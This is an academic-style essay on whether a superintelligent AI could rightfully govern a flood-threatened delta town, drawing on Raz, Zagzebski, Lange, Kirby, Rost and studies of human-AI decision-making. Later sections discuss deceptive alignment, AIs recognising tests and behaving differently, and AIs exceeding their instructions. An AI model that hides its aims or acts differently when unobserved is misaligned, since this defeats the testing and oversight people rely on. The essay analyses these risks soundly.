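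A defender of replacement can avoid this difficulty by putting the idea in terms of evidence. If the AI has already taken account of everything the boatbuilder knows about his street, his knowledge adds no evidence to its forecast. Counting that knowledge again would be a mistake, just as Raz thought it a mistake to count the leaking drain twice after the arbitrator had ruled. This explains why one judgement may replace another without appealing to a reason not to believe for some other reason. But the explanation holds only where the AI has in fact used what he knows.

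McMyler's last objection is that Zagzebski's account also applies to instruments such as thermometers and satellite navigation, which she accepts. A driver may be right to let the navigation system replace her own sense of direction entirely, but she isn't submitting to its will when she takes the next exit. McMyler concludes that replacing one's judgement can't be what makes authority distinctive. He suggests that someone who tells another person what to believe or do takes on part of the responsibility for the result, and that only agents can share responsibility in this way.

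Zagzebski largely concedes this point. She replies that a person who knows better already did so before speaking, which is why even a navigation system can be authoritative for a driver. But she grants that obeying a person adds something, and that the power to give pre-emptive reasons isn't enough for authority "in its most interesting sense". This weakens the four steps. Even if the argument for replacing one's own judgement succeeded completely, it would show only that residents should treat the AI's forecasts as they would the readings of a perfect instrument.

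### A thousand decisions

Raz's main argument for replacing one's own judgement with an authority's compares how often each is mistaken. Suppose a person gives the authority's view extra weight but doesn't always follow it. She makes mistakes as rarely as the authority does in the cases where she ends up agreeing with it, but as often as she always did in the cases where she still contradicts it. So she can match its record only by following it every time.

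Suppose a resident and the AI answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right 99% of the time and she is right 70% of the time. Their errors are independent, so she is just as likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong as when it is right. On average, they are both right on 693 questions and both wrong on 3. They disagree on the other 304, and she is right on 7 of these.

If she always follows the AI, she gets 990 right. If she overrides it in a random tenth of their disagreements, she reverses about 30 of its answers. On average, fewer than one of those reversals will correct a mistake and the rest will introduce new ones, so she gets about 961 right.

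Those figures count against overriding the AI at random, but someone who weighs the evidence needn't do that. When she and the AI disagree, she can work out how likely each of them is to be right. The AI is right in 297 of the 304 disagreements, so she should be about 97.7% confident in its answer. On these figures, a person who weighed correctly would follow the AI every time and would also get 990 right. The track-record argument therefore shows that people shouldn't give their own opinion too much weight, but it doesn't show that they should stop weighing it.

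Weighing can even do better when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose the AI tells her that a mushroom is safe and she thinks it isn't. She is 99% sure that it is safe if she replaces her judgement with the AI's, but 97.7% sure if she weighs both opinions. If eating a poisonous mushroom would be 60 times as bad as throwing away a good one, she should eat it only if she is more than about 98.4% sure. So if she weighs both opinions she will throw it away, which is the better decision given what she knows. If the AI were right 99.9% of the time, though, she would be almost 99.8% sure after weighing, and she should eat the mushroom either way.

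Keren objects that belief offers a third option. A person who disagrees with an expert can suspend judgement, which means giving up the chance of believing something true but avoiding the risk of believing something false. Zagzebski answers that the expert can suspend judgement too, so a person still does best by believing what the expert believes and suspending judgement when the expert does. She allows that someone who cares more about avoiding falsehood than gaining truth might reasonably suspend judgement more often. In any case, many practical decisions don't allow this option, since the boatbuilder, for example, will either have left the delta by October or not.

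### Knowing when one is right

To improve on the AI's record, the resident would have to override it in cases where she is more likely to be right than it is. Being confident isn't enough. Even if she is right 95% of the time on questions about her own street, when she and the AI disagree about one of them, the chance that she is right is only about 16%. If their errors are independent, she should override the AI only on the kinds of question where she is more accurate.

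Suppose there are 100 such questions among the 1,000, and she is right on 99.9% of them. The table shows how many of the 1,000 she would get right, on average, under four policies.

| The AI's accuracy | Always follow | Override a random tenth of disagreements | Override only on her 100 best questions | Override whenever she is right and the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 880 | 909.9 | 970 |
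| 99% | 990 | 961 | 990.9 | 997 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 969.1 | 999 | 999.7 |

The last column shows the most she could gain, which falls from 70 right answers to fewer than one as the AI improves. She can't achieve this gain, because she would need to know in advance which of the AI's answers were wrong. The gain she can get from knowing her own strengths falls from about ten right answers to nothing. If she misjudges which 100 questions she is best at, she will do worse than if she had followed the AI.

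A subject knows things the AI may not, such as what she promised her sister or that a neighbour's cellar floods from a broken pipe, and it is sensible for her to tell it. The philosopher Adam Elga proposed that someone who has evidence an expert lacks should believe what the expert would believe if the expert had it too. With a human expert, who may be unavailable, that takes guesswork. A superintelligence could tell her in a second what it believes given her evidence, and she would then have nothing left to weigh against its answer.

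Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved a more general result about combining two opinions. They consider calibrated forecasters, meaning that when one gives something a 90% chance, it happens 90% of the time. A fixed rule then combines their forecasts into a yes or a no, for example by averaging them or following the more confident forecaster. Any such rule will, in some situations, do worse than the least accurate forecaster, unless it nearly always defers to the same one.

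The following 100 cases show how this can happen. Both forecasters are calibrated, and each alone gets 85 right.

| Cases | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 90% yes | 90% yes | All yes |
| 5 | 90% yes | 80% no | All no |
| 5 | 80% no | 90% yes | All no |
| 45 | 80% no | 80% no | 35 no, 10 yes |

Anyone who goes with the more confident forecaster gets all ten disagreements wrong and ends up with 80. Averaging the two percentages gives the same result. Each forecaster knows how often she is right in general, but not how often she is right when the other disagrees, which is what matters here.

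The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't show that combining opinions usually fails. Peng and colleagues describe two ways to get around it. One is to use forecasters whose errors are independent, which nobody can ensure for a person and an algorithm. The other is to collect data on how both perform on the same cases and learn from it when to trust each one. A resident could do that for flood warnings by recording every time she and the AI disagreed and what the river then did.

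They also find one exception that requires no such data. If a calibrated forecaster is completely certain, it is always safe to follow her forecast. So one party could make the decisions while the other stepped in only to correct obvious mistakes. Raz's own exception for clear mistakes is similar. In a much-discussed case from the literature on expertise, a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. The patient may be 99% sure that her doctor is reliable, but she is much surer that nobody should take 4,000 pills an hour, so she should change her mind about the doctor.

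It would be harder to tell a superintelligence's obvious mistakes from good decisions that looked absurd. In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move in its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that professional commentators at first took for an error. The move was strong, and AlphaGo won the game. The exception for obvious mistakes covers only people who are entitled to be certain, and people feel certain more often than they are entitled to.

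### Lange's conditions for withholding deference

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) applies the dispute between replacing and weighing to existing AI systems. Lange thinks some of them already count as authorities on narrow subjects because they are more reliable than the people who use them. He calls the view that their outputs should replace users' own reasons AI Preemptionism. He argues that three familiar objections to replacing one's judgement with a human expert's are stronger when the expert is an AI, although the view has some appeal, since a program reading X-rays doesn't get tired.

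Experts can fail to consider something that a layperson knows. Lange expects people to notice this less often with an AI, because its reasoning is hidden and its record is so good that they assume it has thought of everything.

People can also become trapped in a community that trusts the wrong authorities. An AI can make this harder to notice, because it may choose much of what its users read and lacks the hesitation and self-doubt that sometimes expose a bad human expert.

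His remaining objection is that someone who replaces her own reasons with a bare verdict has no reasons she understands. A doctor who accepts a program's diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan mattered has given up her own medical reasoning and has no other reasoning to replace it.

These objections would apply differently to a superintelligence. If it really had considered nearly everything, assuming so would be a smaller mistake. It could also explain itself much better than an image classifier can, although a persuasive explanation needn't be true. The worry about being trapped would be more serious, because an AI that governed a town for thirty years would shape most of what its residents knew.

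Lange's alternative is a version of the total evidence view, on which an AI's output contributes to a person's reasons and doesn't replace them. Users should defer to a recognised AI authority by default, but should withhold or revisit that deference in four circumstances:

- **Domain mismatch.** The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the AI.
- **Undermined reliability.** There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
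- **Conflicting authority.** A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- **Novel evidence.** The user has reasons of her own that the AI plausibly did not consider.

When none of these conditions holds, the user defers, so Lange's view is closer to his opponents' than its label suggests. A defender of replacement could accept the first three conditions, because they bear on whether the AI is an authority on the question. Only the fourth lets users weigh their own reasons about the question itself, and the AI may be able to consider those reasons once the user shares them.

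The first condition helps the boatbuilder most, because the AI's record validates its judgement about floods but not about what a working harbour is worth. On Lange's account, the residents should defer to the flood forecast but have no such default reason to defer to the AI's view of the harbour. The third condition would rarely help them, since no person would be comparably reliable. A second superintelligence might be, but if the two had learned from much the same data, their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

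Lange thinks few current systems meet his standard, though medical imaging programs with rigorous clinical testing come close. He also expects his approach to preserve people's skills, because users who must watch for the four conditions have to keep thinking. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason for concern about this. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI to help find growths. Doctors working unaided found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The study was observational, so something else may have changed too. But the doctors were still examining patients and making the decisions themselves, which is roughly the involvement Lange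 hopes will preserve skills.

### What happens when people can override

Studies of people with the power to override an algorithm mostly match the arithmetic of the thousand decisions. In the best-known early work, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues (2018) examined about 758,000 decisions that New York City judges made between 2008 and 2013 on whether to release defendants before trial. They trained a program to predict which defendants would get into further trouble, chiefly by failing to return to court. They estimated that it could have reduced such failures by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures. This was a simulation, and the judges never saw the program's predictions.

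*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who saw an algorithm's recommendations and could reject them. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of these did no better than if they had picked cases at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to use relevant information that it lacked, and they were less likely to overreact to dramatic facts.

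*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the people or the AI did better alone. This shortfall was modest, with a standardised effect of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. Combinations tended to do better than the people alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A superintelligent ruler is by definition an example of the second case. Peng and colleagues cite the same analysis, and add that their theorem gives a reason to expect difficulty in combining people and AI even without human bias.

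Results from 2025 are less uniform. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 92 doctors to work through written cases about how to manage a patient, with or without the language model GPT-4. Those who had it scored 6.5 percentage points higher. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so the doctors' freedom to disagree with it made no measurable difference. The confidence interval for that comparison ran from about 9 points worse to 7 points better, so the trial could have missed a real difference in either direction.

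Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an online fact-checking experiment to examine more closely why people fail to benefit from AI predictions. Participants gave the predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgement and partly because they underrated the AI. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident cases.

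People can also fail to get good advice from a system that could give it. Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models given the descriptions directly named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and did no better than a control group that used whatever source they liked. Some left out important details, and some didn't use the model's suggestions. An adviser's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well its clients will do, and people might misunderstand orders in the same way.

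Newer systems have overtaken all those used in these experiments. Arithmetically, a more accurate system makes a badly chosen override more harmful and a well-chosen one less useful, so the case against overriding should grow stronger on tasks like these. The designs might also improve. Peng and colleagues recommend letting people learn from their past disagreements with the system, but most of the experiments gave them little chance to do so.

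### Decisions without an answer key

These studies could score people because there were answers to check against. A defendant either returns to court or doesn't, and a claim in a fact-checking task has a known verdict. The treatment cases were less clear, because doctors had written the marking scheme. Agreement with experts is a good measure of competence when the experts are the best judges available, but scoring a superintelligence this way would penalise it wherever it knew better than they did.

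Bail decisions show a limit of this checking. The simulated program could have reduced failures to return to court or kept more people out of jail, and predictions alone can't determine which it should have done. The choice depends on how much a night in jail matters compared with a missed hearing. A judge who overrides the algorithm because she thinks the city jails too many people is disagreeing about that choice, not predicting worse, but her decision may count as a worse prediction in a study that measures missed hearings.

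The track-record argument is still valid for moral questions. If the AI were right about them 99% of the time and a resident 70%, she would do best to follow it, even if that made her uncomfortable, unless it mattered more that she decide for herself. But nobody has counted the AI's moral errors, so the 99% is an assumption. A resident who rejects it needn't be overconfident, because she may have no record of how often she or the AI is right on moral questions.

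A single political order often involves both kinds of question. The boatbuilder could replace his tide tables with the AI's forecast, but he would still have no score to consult on whether the town should move.

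## 2021 onwards: whether subjects can tell that the ruler qualifies

The boatbuilder's lack of a score affects whether the AI has authority over him, as well as what he should believe. In his 2006 article, Raz held that a ruler has no authority over people who cannot tell that it meets the conditions for authority. The orders of an AI that met all of them would still not bind the delta's residents if they had no reliable way of finding this out.

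The knowability condition, as Placani sets it out, requires that subjects be able to learn through reasonable inquiry that the ruler meets both the normal justification thesis and the independence condition. Raz expected more inquiry where the possible improvement was more important. In Placani's example, the board of a yacht club bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member who hardly cares about slides can satisfy herself in a minute that the board runs the marina well enough. A ruler that decides where people live would call for much more inquiry.

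Raz added the condition because he saw authority as something people use. A walker in fog can use a mountain guide only if he can pick her out. If ten strangers all claim to know the way and only one does, he will pick the right one only by luck. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, quotes Raz's conclusion that "to exist authorities must be knowable".

Kirby finds this explanation incomplete. People might reliably do what a good ruler ordered because they feared its police, without believing that it was legitimate. He suggests that Raz had in mind people who are trying to act well and want a way to do so. Raz wrote that someone who follows an authority keeps her "ultimate self-reliance", because she uses her own judgement to decide whom to follow. That was also his answer to Wolff, and it works only if she is in a position to judge.

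### Placani's objections

Placani's first objection uses Raz's own distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. To accept a claim is to act on the assumption that it is true, because one thinks there is enough reason to do so. In an example Placani takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, a person believes a tall ladder is stable but won't climb it until she has checked. One can also accept a claim without believing it, as when a scientist works with a theory she doubts.

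Placani argues that Raz's test can support only acceptance. If the boatbuilder would do better by treating the AI's orders as binding, he has a practical reason to act as if the AI were legitimate. But this reason is not evidence that the AI is legitimate, so it can't support the belief that the knowability condition requires.

If Raz's theory is true, however, passing the test is what makes a ruler legitimate, so anyone who knows that the AI passes has an excellent reason to believe that it is legitimate. Placani's objection therefore depends on something like Darwall's charge that Raz offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. The objection has more force on a smaller point, which is that Raz's two conditions are not always sufficient, so a subject who has checked both may still not know whether the ruler is legitimate. Other moral considerations may matter too, and an AI raises more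 of them than a yacht club does.

Another objection concerns values that people can't compare. To know that the independence condition holds, a subject must compare the importance of conforming to reason with the importance of deciding for herself. Raz conceded that sometimes neither outweighs the other, so that "whether one is then subject to authority is undetermined". The boatbuilder may be in this position when he compares a safer life uphill with choosing how to spend his old age. If so, a superintelligence couldn't help him, because there would be no answer to find. The concession doesn't affect easy cases such as the dose of a blood thinner, but it leaves gaps in a ruler's authority, probably on the matters people care about most.

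Placani's remaining objection is that Raz never fully explains "right reason", the standard that authority is supposed to help people meet. People with different values and traditions will disagree about whether a ruler has brought them closer to it. Rules also don't show the reasons behind them. A member of the yacht club can't tell from the ban whether the board considered children's safety or only the view from the bar. Placani also cites the legal theorist Martin's point that Raz's conditions seem to require subjects to keep checking whether an authority serves their reasons, while the pre-emption thesis requires them to set those reasons aside.

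Raz can answer Martin's point, because an exclusionary reason leaves the member free to investigate the board's record. He can also say that she needn't know what right reason requires in each case, just as the walker needn't know the path. Placani replies that subjects should at least be able to check whether an authority has done what it said it would do. Yacht club members can do this fairly easily, since they can see whether boats collide and whether the club is solvent. It is harder on the delta, where the residents disagree about what would count as success.

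### Whether a subject has to believe in the ruler

Kirby asks whether, on Raz's theory, a person must believe that a ruler is legitimate before its orders can bind her. He finds support for both answers in Raz's writings.

Raz's passages on knowability and self-reliance suggest that a subject must be able to tell that the ruler qualifies. But in a 1998 article on political disagreement, he argued that a government founded on sound principles keeps its authority over citizens who mistakenly reject them. He mentioned Nazis and religious extremists as people whom the rest of society needs a government to control. Raz was a perfectionist about government, which means he thought a state may act on the truth about what makes a life good even when its citizens disagree about it. If citizens escaped the state's authority by failing to see that truth, the state would lack authority over the people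 he thought it most needed to govern.

Perhaps Raz required only that people could come to believe that the ruler qualifies by looking into it, as the word "knowable" suggests. Kirby replies that on questions such as abortion and animal rights, long inquiry has entrenched people's disagreements. If inquiry did end them, a government could base its authority on what everyone would agree to and wouldn't need Raz's theory.

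Raz also wrote that people of normal capacities are "in principle" able to understand a justified principle. Kirby imagines that the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick was right about politics, and that John Rawls, whose theory of justice was very different, studied the question at length and still disagreed. Kirby argues that Rawls could "in principle" have believed Nozick only in the sense that he could have done so if he had been a different person, and that in this sense even a dog could believe Nozick, since it could do so if it were a libertarian philosopher.

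Kirby concludes that Raz must choose whether to include a belief condition. If he does, authority is consistent with people acting on their own judgement, but a perfectionist government has no authority over those who can't see that it is right. If he doesn't, the government keeps that authority, but those people are no longer following it by their own judgement.

Suppose a resident of the delta believes that God gave her family its land. She honestly examines the AI's record for a year and still thinks that no machine may send her away. If authority over her requires that she be able to come to believe that the ruler qualifies, the order to leave doesn't bind her, though it may bind her brother, whom the same evidence convinced. Without that requirement, the order binds them both, but she would be obeying a ruler that her own judgement rejects. Anyone who defends the machine with Raz's theory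 needs his answer to Wolff, which depends on people using their own judgement. So a defender can hardly drop the requirement, and has to accept that the AI's authority will vary with what its subjects can find out.

Kirby notices a passage that might let Raz keep both views, in which Raz says that a government's power can properly extend to people who don't accept its authority. The AI might then have authority only over the residents who reliably believe in its authority, and permission to use force on the others. Kirby points out the strange result that a state could restrain people who didn't believe in its authority but couldn't punish them for breaking the law, since the law would never have bound them.

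### Legitimacy that people cannot detect

Brinkmann (2023) argues in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* that a government can be legitimate or illegitimate even when people of average mental capacities have no feasible way of knowing which it is. By legitimacy he means at least permission to use force, which is less than a power to impose duties. He describes a conscript, Anthony, who looks hard for evidence that his country's war is just and finds none. The war is just, but only for reasons that senior politicians and diplomats keep secret. Brinkmann grants that forcing Anthony to fight seems troubling, but he maintains his view.

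His main argument starts from the widely shared view that an extremely unjust government is illegitimate. But people can't always recognise extreme injustice. Many past societies depended on slavery or colonial exploitation, and some of their members could not see that this was wrong. So people may be unable to tell that a government is illegitimate.

He also argues that people need the idea of legitimacy to criticise those in power. What people can find out depends partly on their place in society, and so on the institutions that govern it. If a government could be illegitimate only when its subjects were able to notice, it could avoid being illegitimate by shaping their minds so that they couldn't.

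The philosopher Fabienne Peter has objected that the main purpose of legitimacy is to settle how people should act, which it can't do if nobody has access to the facts that determine whether a ruler is legitimate. Brinkmann answers that legitimacy has several purposes. He compares it with university grades, which both record merit and encourage students, so nobody can work out how to grade from one purpose alone. He thinks that even a duty to obey could exist without the subject's knowledge. For example, a feminist government that set out to dismantle patriarchy might have a right to obedience from sexists who couldn't see that it did.

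If Brinkmann is right, the boatbuilder may have a duty that he can't discover. He would then do wrong by staying, though it would be hard to blame him. But Brinkmann's strongest arguments are about governments whose illegitimacy is hidden, and a defender of the AI needs a case of hidden legitimacy. In his examples of that, the diplomats and the reformers know the truth, whereas with a superintelligence, perhaps only the AI would know. His point about criticism also counts against the AI, because a machine that had shaped what the residents knew for thirty years would be well placed to hide an injustice from them.

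### Judging well and meaning well

To know that the AI passes Raz's test, a resident has to know that it judges better than she does and that it uses its judgement to serve her. It could do the first without the second, just as an accountant may understand a client's finances far better than the client does and use that understanding to rob him. The dependence thesis requires a ruler to base its directives on its subjects' own reasons, so a brilliant ruler with other purposes would not meet it.

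Superior intelligence is evidence only that the AI judges better. Kirby thinks intuition can be good enough for judging matters such as an authority's good faith, although further evidence may overturn it. Raz likewise thought people could come to recognise an authority by reflecting on particular events, without being able to say exactly what convinced them. Such judgments work tolerably well between people who have dealt with each other for years, but nobody has comparable experience of a superintelligence, which could also learn what makes people trust someone and imitate it.

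Rost mentions what AI safety researchers call deceptive alignment, in which a system seems to share its makers' aims while they evaluate it but pursues other aims once it is in use. Suppose the residents initially see a 5% chance that the AI has hidden aims that would eventually lead it to harm them. A well-meaning AI would give them thirty good years, and so would one with hidden aims unless it gave itself away. The table shows how worried they should still be after those thirty years.

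| Chance each year that an AI with hidden aims gives itself away | Chance that the AI has hidden aims, after 30 good years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 3.7% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% |

A clean record is very reassuring if the ruler would be a clumsy deceiver, because a clumsy deceiver would probably have slipped by now. A superintelligence would presumably belong in the last row, where thirty years of perfect service barely change the residents' estimate. The better the AI's judgement, the less residents can learn about its motives from its good behaviour.

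The residents might get evidence about the AI's motives in other ways. A spectator who can't follow a chess grandmaster's reasoning can still know that he is trying to win, because she knows about the prize money and his reputation. The residents might similarly know how engineers built the AI and what they trained it to do. They might also examine its internal workings, but Rost observes that current methods pick out individual features of AI models without explaining the models' decisions.

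### Three thousand tests

Engineers can also test the AI before anyone relies on it, by setting up situations in which a badly motivated system could misbehave and counting how often the AI does. Suppose they run 3,000 independent tests and find no serious failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. More generally, after *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*.

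This limit still allows many failures if the ruler makes many decisions. If the AI gave each of the 4,000 residents one order a day, it would give about 1.46 million orders a year, and a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,460 serious failures a year. The engineers would need about 4.4 million tests without a serious failure to show, with the same confidence, that the rate was below one a year.

The calculation also applies only to cases like those tested. If the engineers tested the AI on evacuations, they have learned little about what it would do if ordered to choose between the harbour and the hospital, or if residents tried to switch it off. They would also learn much less from 3,000 slight variations on one situation than from 3,000 different situations.

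Finally, the AI must behave the same way when nobody is testing it. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and research institutes reported that some advanced systems could recognise tests and that some had exceeded their instructions. Neither finding proves that a system has hidden aims, because a system might recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere, and one that exceeds its instructions may only be taking its task too far. But testers can't assume that a system will behave the same way outside a test. A habit of exceeding instructions is also a bad sign in a ruler that is supposed to stay out of matters people should decide for themselves.

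If the AI recognised 2,700 of the 3,000 tests and would behave differently when it thought nobody was checking, only the other 300 tests would count, and the upper limit on its failure rate would rise from 0.1% to about 1%. To rely on that limit, the engineers would have to know that 300 tests had gone unrecognised. If the AI recognised all of them, the tests would set no limit on how often it failed outside the tests. A superintelligence would probably recognise most tests, and engineers could hardly simulate convincingly the moment when it became too powerful for anyone to stop.

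### Rost's six tests of authority

Rost uses "governance" to cover arrangements such as central banks and courts as well as elected governments. He draws six tests from theories of governance and applies them to a superintelligence with a limited constitutional role. He assumes that the superintelligence at least tries to do its job, so any failures he finds would remain even if no one doubted its motives.

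| Test | Question | Rost's finding for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Could citizens assess and accept its justifications? | Structural failure that requires new theory |
| Accountability | Could people obtain reasons from it and impose sanctions? | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Could people correct it or shut it down? | Failure that technical progress might fix, though this is disputed |
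| Non-domination | Could people effectively contest what it did? | Structural failure that requires new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Would it keep to problems that lower levels of government can't handle? | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Institutional resilience | Would the rest of the system survive if it failed? | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if it would persist however people implemented the arrangement. He traces the failures in legitimacy and non-domination to an assumption that political theory had never needed to state, that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Comparable minds also keep the tests independent of one another in human institutions. If a central bank explains its reasoning badly, legislators can still compare inflation with its target and replace the bank's governor. With a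 superintelligence, legislators might be unable to judge the explanation, the results or the need for a replacement, so several safeguards would weaken together.

Rost considers the objection that his tests come from democratic and republican theory and so guarantee a bad result for a superintelligence. He replies that they give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human rulers, but not that they are fair to a ruler whose reasoning people can't follow. If citizens must be able to assess a ruler's justifications, such a ruler will fail however well it governs. Rost acknowledges that some failures may expose limits in the theories, and he separates reasoning that is hidden from people, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning they couldn't follow even with full access.

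Rost's hopes for Raz's theory depend on subjects being able to assess a ruler's track record, and he claims that Raz restricted the theory to cases where they can do so independently. Raz's 2006 condition is broader, because it requires a reliable belief but doesn't say that the belief must come from a track record. Kirby quotes a passage in which Raz allows people to rely partly on testimony, as a patient does when she trusts a surgeon because a medical board has licensed him. But the board's members must have had their own evidence, and for a superintelligence that evidence would have to come from its record, from tests or from inspecting how it works. Rost's version is therefore close to what the condition would require in practice.

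### Where people can check the outcome

Flood forecasts are the easiest case for subjects to check. If the AI predicts on Monday that a street will be under two metres of water by Friday, the residents can leave and still check the forecast against the gauge when they return, because their leaving doesn't affect the river. After a few hundred such forecasts, they can know how reliable the AI is about floods without understanding its models. If the AI also runs the gauges, they can drive a marked pole into the riverbank to measure the water themselves.

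Rost argues that a superintelligent ruler would often change the conditions that people need for such a check. Suppose the AI opens a sluice upstream and announces that it has prevented a flood. The river stays low, but it would also have stayed low if no flood had been coming. The residents could compare their river with a similar one that the AI doesn't control, much as economists judge a central bank even though its decisions change the economy. These comparisons will be rougher than a reading from a pole, but they are still evidence.

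Rost also worries that the AI could anticipate how people would measure its success and influence the result. If the town judged it by the number of drownings, it could improve its score by closing the harbour, a loss the town would not have counted. The town could add the harbour to its measures, but the AI would understand better than anyone whether the new list captured what the residents valued. Rost calls this a regress, because people need good measures to judge the AI and would need something like the AI's abilities to judge the measures. This is a serious difficulty if the AI's authority covers everything, but much less serious if it covers only depths of water, which people can measure without deciding what they value.

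Even the factual part of the order to resettle is hard to check. Suppose the AI's reason is that the delta now faces a 2% chance of a catastrophic flood every year. If that is exactly right, there is still about a 55% chance that the delta will go thirty years without one. The old boatbuilder's grandchildren could see that the town had not flooded and wrongly conclude that the AI had made a mistake. They would learn more if it had made the same forecast for a hundred separate towns, because about 45 of them should have flooded by then if the forecast was right.

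Evidence from any number of towns could not settle what the harbour was worth. People who moved to the hills may later say they are glad, but they will have adapted to living there, and the AI may have influenced what they think. Engineers could look for indirect evidence of good moral judgement, for example by training a similar system only on texts written before 1700 and seeing whether it came to condemn slavery. A good result would be encouraging, but it would concern a question that people have since settled and would provide no evidence about the motives of the AI that governed the delta.

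Under the knowability condition, the AI's authority could differ from one order to another. The residents could have enough evidence to know they should obey an order to leave while the river was rising, at least if the town could switch the AI off and hidden aims could do only limited harm. They have much less reason to be confident about the permanent move. Rost similarly suggests confining such an AI to areas where people can assess outcomes, and having several systems check one another. Under this restriction, the order to resettle wouldn't bind anyone even if the AI was right. Some people would stay because of that, and a flood might kill them. They could still take the order as advice, and given what they know about the AI's forecasts, it would be good advice about the river.
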